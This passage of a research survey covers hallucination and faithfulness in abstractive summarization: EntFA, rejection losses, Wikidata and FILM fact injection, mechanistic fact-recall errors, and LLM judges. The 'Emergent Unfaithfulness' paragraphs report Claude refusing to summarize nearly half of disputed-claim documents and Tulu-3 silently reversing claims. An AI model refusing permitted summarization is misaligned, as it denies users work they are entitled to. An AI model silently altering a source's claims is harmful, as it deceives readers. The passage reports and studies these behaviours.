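| Loss truncation, strongest setting | 42.7 | 84.1% | 20.7% | 26.7 | 38.8 |
| Filippova's rule as reward | 43.2 | 87.4% | 21.7% | 24.2 | 31.3 |
| EntFA reward, r = 2 | 44.6 | 90.1% | 24.0% | 26.5 | 37.3 |
| EntFA reward, r = 4 | 43.0 | 92.5% | 22.4% | 27.3 | 40.8 |

EntFA produced both the training reward and the score for true entities, which rose from 82.8% to 92.5%. A summarizer trained this way may learn to avoid entities that EntFA labels false, including true ones that it mislabels. Scores on FEQA and DAE, which were not used in training, also rose, by 1.4 and 6.2 points. A later evaluation by the same group found a gain of 1.2 points on FactCC. All three metrics measure whether the document supports the summary, so they cannot confirm that the summarizer kept its true additions. FEQA and DAE also had almost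 no correlation with human judgments on FRANK. The paper reports no human comparison of the summaries.

The reference summaries written by journalists provide better evidence for the detector. Cao and colleagues searched them for entities that a BART summarizer had added. The references contained 50.5% of the additions that EntFA classified as true, but only 12.7% of those it classified as false.

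The stronger reward lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.1 points, probably in part because the summarizer generated fewer of the unsupported details found in the references. In a separate experiment, the team kept the training set the same size and increased the share of references with unsupported entities. ROUGE rose and the share of true entities fell.

### Likely but false, unlikely but true

EntFA treats a high posterior probability as a sign of truth, but a likely entity can still be false. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave a BART model trained on XSum an article about Jung Lee, "a well-known French writer who was born in Paris". The summary called Lee one of South Korea's best-known writers. They also replaced the names in Wikipedia biographies with names from other countries but left the stated nationality unchanged. BART gave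 the nationality suggested by the new name in 27% of summaries with Asian names, 13% with European names and 3% with American names.

The errors were most common for countries that the pretrained model linked most strongly with particular names (rank correlation of about 0.8). Because EntFA uses the same pretrained model, it would probably also rate "South Korea" as likely.

In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) found that summarizers hallucinate more when they are uncertain, and suggest that the models then fall back on text that was frequent in training. When a model is uncertain, their method chooses words by how much the document raises their probability. However, *HACK* (2025) reports that newer language models made 9% to 43% of their hallucinations with high certainty, on questions they were able to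 answer correctly.

True entities can also look unlikely. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled words and phrases in biographies written by ChatGPT and found that 15% were hallucinated. They then tried to detect these errors using probabilities from 17 other language models. With Llama3-8B at its best threshold, flagging low-probability items caught 74% of the hallucinated ones, but only 18% of the flagged items were hallucinated. The models were given no source document, so the test is more relevant to EntFA's prior than to its posterior. In Cao's data, the prior ranked a random true entity above a random false one about 62% of the time, and the posterior did so about 91% of the time.

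The posterior also depends on its training data. When Cao and colleagues trained the conditional model on CNN/DailyMail instead of XSum, it assigned very low probabilities to many true additions in the XSum summaries. They concluded that BART had learned many of these facts from XSum's training articles. Such knowledge also goes out of date. XSum ends in 2017 and Juncker left office in 2019, so EntFA might still accept Juncker's name in a summary of a 2020 article about the Commission's president.

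### Declining to learn from noisy words

Later in 2022, the group tried a method that needs no labels for truth. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, gave the summarizer an extra option, rejection, alongside the words in its vocabulary. If p is the probability of the correct next token and p_r the probability of rejection, the loss for that token is:

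−(1 − p_r) log(p / (1 − p_r)) − α log(1 − p_r)

When the article gives no basis for predicting a name or number, the model can reduce the first term by raising the rejection probability p_r instead of learning to guess. The second term penalizes rejection so that the model doesn't reject everything. The team applied this loss only to entities. The model never outputs a rejection when it writes a summary, but the search penalizes candidates with high rejection probabilities. For example, one reference summary mentions £12.8m in funding for a cancer research centre, a figure missing from the article. Ordinary BART produced six candidates with six different wrong amounts, while the new model wrote that details of the centre "have been revealed".

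The new loss alone raised the share of summaries that FactCC classified as consistent from 22.8% to 26.1%, with ROUGE-1 unchanged at 45.1. With the strongest penalty, the share reached 32.3%, but ROUGE-1 fell to 41.4. On the entities labelled for EntFA, the model rejected 77.6% of the false additions, but also 25.4% of the true ones and 13.0% of the supported entities. Doubling α lowered the combined rejection rate for true additions and supported entities from about 15% to 6.8%, but also lowered the rate for false additions to 68.7%. *I Don't Know* (2024) later gave general language models a similar option by training them to favour a special token when they would otherwise make a mistake.

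## Facts from knowledge bases and from a model's own memory

The detector EntFA judges an addition by the probability BART assigns it, without consulting an outside source. In their 2022 knowledge-base study, Dong and colleagues used Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as subject, relation and object. They wanted to know how much of the outside information in reference summaries such a database could supply, and whether a summarizer could use it.

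### One link away in Wikidata

Their main example is an XSum article about a fire at "Plasgran in Manea Road, Wimblington". T5, a summarizer with three billion parameters, placed the fire at a recycling centre in Oxfordshire. The journalist's summary placed it at a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire. The published excerpt of the article names neither county, so it gives no direct basis for choosing between them. One Wikidata fact does:

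Wimblington → historic county → Cambridgeshire

To find out how common such links are, the team used Google's language software to match the entities in each article and reference summary to Wikidata entries, so that "US" and "United States" counted as the same place. They collected the Wikidata facts whose subject is an entity in the article. The table shows how many of the places named in the reference summaries these facts cover. The CNN/DailyMail column includes only examples whose reference summary names at least one place missing from the article.

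| Where the place can be found | XSum | CNN/DailyMail subset |
|---|---|---|
| In the article | 40.1% | 52.3% |
| In the article or one link away | 59.8% | 65.4% |
| Up to two links away | 60.2% | 66.1% |
| Up to three links away | 60.3% | 66.2% |

The XSum articles lack 59.9% of the places named in their summaries, and about a third of these are one link away in the knowledge base. A second link adds only 0.4 percentage points, while the average number of facts per article rises from 790 to 5,365. Single links supply another 19% of the places, but only 13% of the organizations and 8% of the people.

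Dong and colleagues conclude that journalists use world knowledge in the reference summaries and models learn to do the same, so many hallucinations do not come from poor learning. The figures fit this view but may overstate the role of these links. With 790 facts per article, some common places would match by chance, and the paper gives no comparison with facts from unrelated articles. Two thirds of the missing places also remain unexplained. Wikidata has gaps, and its facts can be newer than the articles. At the time of the study, it listed Joe Biden as US president, which was wrong for any article in XSum.

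### Adding facts to the input

The simplest way to give a summarizer these facts is to write them out after the article, as in "Simon Coveney country of citizen Ireland". The team trained T5 on XSum with location facts added this way and compared the result with two controls.

| Added to the article | ROUGE-1 | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.67 | 23.71 |
| Random words | 44.40 | 23.72 |
| Random facts | 44.59 | 24.11 |
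| Linked location facts | 44.83 | 24.15 |

Adding random words alone produced 0.73 of the 1.16-point gain in ROUGE-1. Linked facts beat random facts by only 0.24 points on ROUGE-1 and 0.04 on FactCC. Elsewhere in the paper, T5 scores 45.14 on ROUGE-1 with nothing added, so differences between training runs may be larger than any of these effects.

Most of the facts also never reached the model, because its input could hold only 1,024 tokens, including the article. At about 7.8 tokens each, 790 facts take up some 6,200 tokens.

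### Refilling blanks from a fact memory

The other method masks the entities in a draft and refills them, as SpanFact does, but it can insert names that don't appear in the article. It uses the Fact Injected Language Model (FILM), which Verga and others developed earlier.

1. T5 writes a draft summary.
2. The system replaces the entities with blanks: "A large fire has broken out at a ___ in ___".
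3. FILM reads the article and the masked draft, and computes a vector for each blank.
4. It compares that vector with the keys in its fact memory. Each key combines a subject and a relation, such as Wimblington and "historic county".
5. It retrieves the objects that belong to the best-matching keys, such as Cambridgeshire, and uses them to predict the missing entity.

The memory is separate from the input, so it can hold millions of facts. In the Wimblington example, the revised summary correctly names "a plastic recycling centre in Cambridgeshire".

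The table shows the share of entities in XSum summaries that match the reference, before and after revision.

| Entity type | In the article? | T5 draft | After FILM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | No | 68.7% | 73.4% |
| | Yes | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| People | No | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| | Yes | 79.8% | 72.6% |
| Organizations | No | 66.8% | 50.1% |
| | Yes | 74.0% | 55.5% |

FILM gained 4.7 points for places missing from the article. A second T5 model that filled the same blanks without a fact memory gained almost nothing, which suggests that the stored facts helped. But FILM gained only 0.7 points on the CNN/DailyMail subset.

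FILM worsened the results for people and organizations. Dong and colleagues suggest that Wikidata covers these types less well, or that the relevant facts are harder to pick out. Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because organizations lost far more accuracy than people even though single links supply more of the missing organizations than of the missing people.

Matching the reference is also an imperfect test of truth. If FILM changes "Manhattan" to "New York City", the sentence may still be true, but it is scored as an error. A match doesn't guarantee that the sentence is true either, because the draft may make a different claim about the same place.

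The team therefore asked three annotators to compare entities before and after revision, using search engines where necessary. The annotators preferred the revised entity in 26.7% of 288 judgments and the original in 22.3%, and found both wrong in another 31.3%. The paper reports the preference as statistically significant, but it rests on only about 77 judgments against 64. A simple sign test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

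The match for places improved, but the faithfulness scores fell slightly. On XSum, FactCC dropped from 22.8 to 21.3, and a measure of whether the entities agree with the article dropped from 73.9 to 73.2. Dong and colleagues expected this conflict, since a score based on the article does not improve when Oxfordshire is replaced with Cambridgeshire. But the T5 reviser without a fact memory lowered FactCC to the same 21.3, so the outside facts may not be the cause.

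### Two ways to get a fact wrong

Before FILM made any changes, T5's drafts matched more than two thirds of the missing places. A model can evidently supply many outside facts from its own weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024; Dong is last author) studies what happens inside a model when it gets such a fact wrong. Its prompts were short and included no document, so every error was a mistake about the world.

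The models they studied process text in layers. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Earlier research suggested that a model recalls a fact in two steps:

- **Enrichment:** MLPs in the lower layers retrieve attributes of the subject. For France, these might include Paris, the euro and wine.
- **Extraction:** attention heads in the upper layers select the attribute that the prompt asks for.

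Yu and colleagues built a set of about 80,000 prompts with one correct answer each, such as "The capital city of France is". Llama-2 answered about half of the prompts they kept correctly, and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, about a quarter. To see which step had failed, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens. It applies the model's final output layer to an intermediate vector z:

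p(z) = softmax(E · LayerNorm(z))

Here LayerNorm rescales the vector, and the matrix E turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers attributed an error to extraction if the correct answer ranked in the top 1% in at least one layer's MLP output for the subject, and to enrichment otherwise.

By this test, extraction caused 78% of the false answers from Llama-2 and 70% of those from Pythia, but only 33% of those from GPT-J. The cutoff is generous; for Llama-2 it is rank 320, so an answer could count as retrieved even if 300 other tokens outranked it. A stricter cutoff would reclassify some extraction errors as enrichment errors.

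The team then tested whether these components cause the errors. Their measure was y = log(p(false answer) / p(true answer)), which is above zero when the model prefers the false answer. The test had three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the intermediate vectors.
2. Add random noise to the subject, and keep the cases in which the noise shifts the model towards the true answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved vector from the first run put back, and measure how y changes.

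If restoring a vector brings the false answer back, that vector helped cause the error. Enrichment failures depended mostly on lower-layer MLPs at the subject, and extraction failures on upper-layer attention just before the answer. The paper's description uses the second run as the baseline for the third, but its formula uses the first.

In extraction failures, the subject was strongly associated with both answers, but more strongly with the false one. In enrichment failures, both associations were weak. The nationality errors that Ladhak and colleagues found, in which a name outweighed the stated nationality, look similar to extraction failures. Average entropy, which rises with uncertainty, was 4.76 for extraction failures and 4.54 for enrichment failures. Models were therefore less certain in extraction failures, although Yu and colleagues write the opposite.

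To repair both steps, the team added a term to the usual training loss. With x as the question, y now as the correct answer and y′ as the model's false one, the term is:

L = −Σ log p_MLP(y | x) − Σ log [p_att(y | x) / p_att(y′ | x)]

The sums run over selected layers and use probabilities from the logit lens. The first part raises the correct answer's probability in the MLP outputs, and the second raises it relative to the false answer's in the attention outputs.

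The researchers trained each model on questions it had answered wrongly, then tested it on paraphrases of those questions and on other questions it had originally answered correctly. The table compares results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, for their method and ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Training | Paraphrases correct | Earlier correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Ordinary | 41.8% | 82.3% |
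| | With repair term | 47.6% | 95.5% |
| Pythia | Ordinary | 37.9% | 89.9% |
| | With repair term | 46.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-J | Ordinary | 34.4% | 86.0% |
| | With repair term | 43.8% | 89.4% |

With this method, the models learned more of the answers, with less disruption to what they already knew. But they still missed more than half of the paraphrased questions, even though training had included the correct answer to every one. The experiment did not test whether the method helped them answer new questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

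### When a model corrects its source

A model that recalls facts better can write a less faithful summary if the document is wrong. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term Harmful Factuality Hallucination (HFH) for when a model corrects an error in its source, so the output is true but unfaithful. For example, if a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, a summary that calls him Chinese hides the mistake from a teacher.

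The researchers replaced entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and had models summarize the altered texts. They chose replacements in two ways, either by adding noise to an entity's numerical representation and taking the nearest word, or by having GPT-4o pick a plausible substitute. A summary showed HFH if it contained the original entity but not the replacement. Most summaries left out most entities, so the table also gives the rate among entities that a summary mentioned in either form, calculated from the published figures.

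| Model | Noise: all entities | Noise: mentioned entities | Substitute: all entities | Substitute: mentioned entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

GPT-4o corrected more altered entities than GPT-4o-mini, and the larger Llama model corrected more than the smaller one. Li and colleagues had expected models that know more to make more corrections. GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of altered entities in the first quarter of a text but only 1.0% in the last quarter, in large part because summaries rarely mention late entities. Among entities that the summaries mentioned, it corrected about 41% from the first quarter and 21% from the last. Instructing GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use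 only the given text roughly halved their HFH.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whole claims instead of single entities. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim was consistent with models' beliefs. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a clearly separate warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized about 99% of the documents consistent with its beliefs and 66.7% of the others, the largest gap among the models tested.

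That figure counts refusals as failures. On safety-related topics, such as health misinformation, Claude refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents with disputed claims and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim in 6.2% of them before it was trained on people's preferences between answers and in 46.9% afterward. Readers can see a refusal, but they have to check the source to notice a silent reversal.

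### Models as judges of summaries

Researchers increasingly use language models to check summaries, and a model's own knowledge can interfere with this task too. To test this, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built FHSumBench, a set of 1,336 summaries, in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They took correct summaries, some of them from the data that Cao, Dong and Cheung had labelled for EntFA, and inserted true descriptions of entities (such as "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom") or false ones ("Belfast, a city in America"). The table shows how often each model chose the right category.

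| Judge | True addition | False addition | No addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntFA | 23.6% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 94.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 21.8% | 94.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o, with retrieved evidence | 47.7% | 82.9% | 47.8% |

EntFA averaged 31% over the three categories, no better than guessing. It transferred poorly from BART's XSum summaries to inserted descriptions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did much better but still missed most true additions. In 19 of 30 errors that the researchers examined, GPT-4o marked a summary as having no additions when the summary contained a true one, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the addition as supported by the article. In one case it called "home nation of the United Kingdom" a true but irrelevant description of Scotland, then labelled the summary faithful.

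The false additions were probably easier to catch than real errors, because Qi and colleagues drew them at random from descriptions of other entities. An error like placing a fire in Marseille in "northern France" is harder to notice.

### How often recent models add unsupported content

A common measure is the share of summaries that contain information missing from the source, whether or not that information is true. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post, gives March 2026 figures from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which has models summarize a private collection of articles. The rate was 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates from a different test, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. The two sets do not show a trend because the articles and judging methods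 differ.

*Faithful by Design* (2026), a small study of clinical-trial summaries, also found that unsupported claims were the summaries' main weakness. One annotator scored 51 examples from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims had the lowest average score, 1.55.

### Legal summaries that need outside facts

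In some fields, a summary limited to its source would leave out information readers need. An expert summary of a 2019 EU regulation on financial prospectuses, for example, mentions a 2020 regulation that amended it. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025) found in *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away* that about two thirds of the entities in expert summaries of EU and French legal documents did not appear in the documents.

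They tried to supply these entities from other documents in the same collection. Their system linked related documents in a graph, picked 20 entities from a document's neighbours and placed them before the document's text. A summarizer trained this way on EU law reproduced 29% of the experts' outside entities that appeared in the collection, compared with 19% without the added entities. The share of entities the researchers counted as false fell from 73% to 68%.

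That last measure has the same weakness as FILM's location score. It counts every entity missing from the expert summary as false, even one that appears in the source document, so the true error rate is probably lower than 68%. But some errors were real, such as when another version of the system cited Regulation 2017/1939, a different law, instead of 2017/1938 in one summary. Bendahman and colleagues had not yet completed an evaluation by legal experts.
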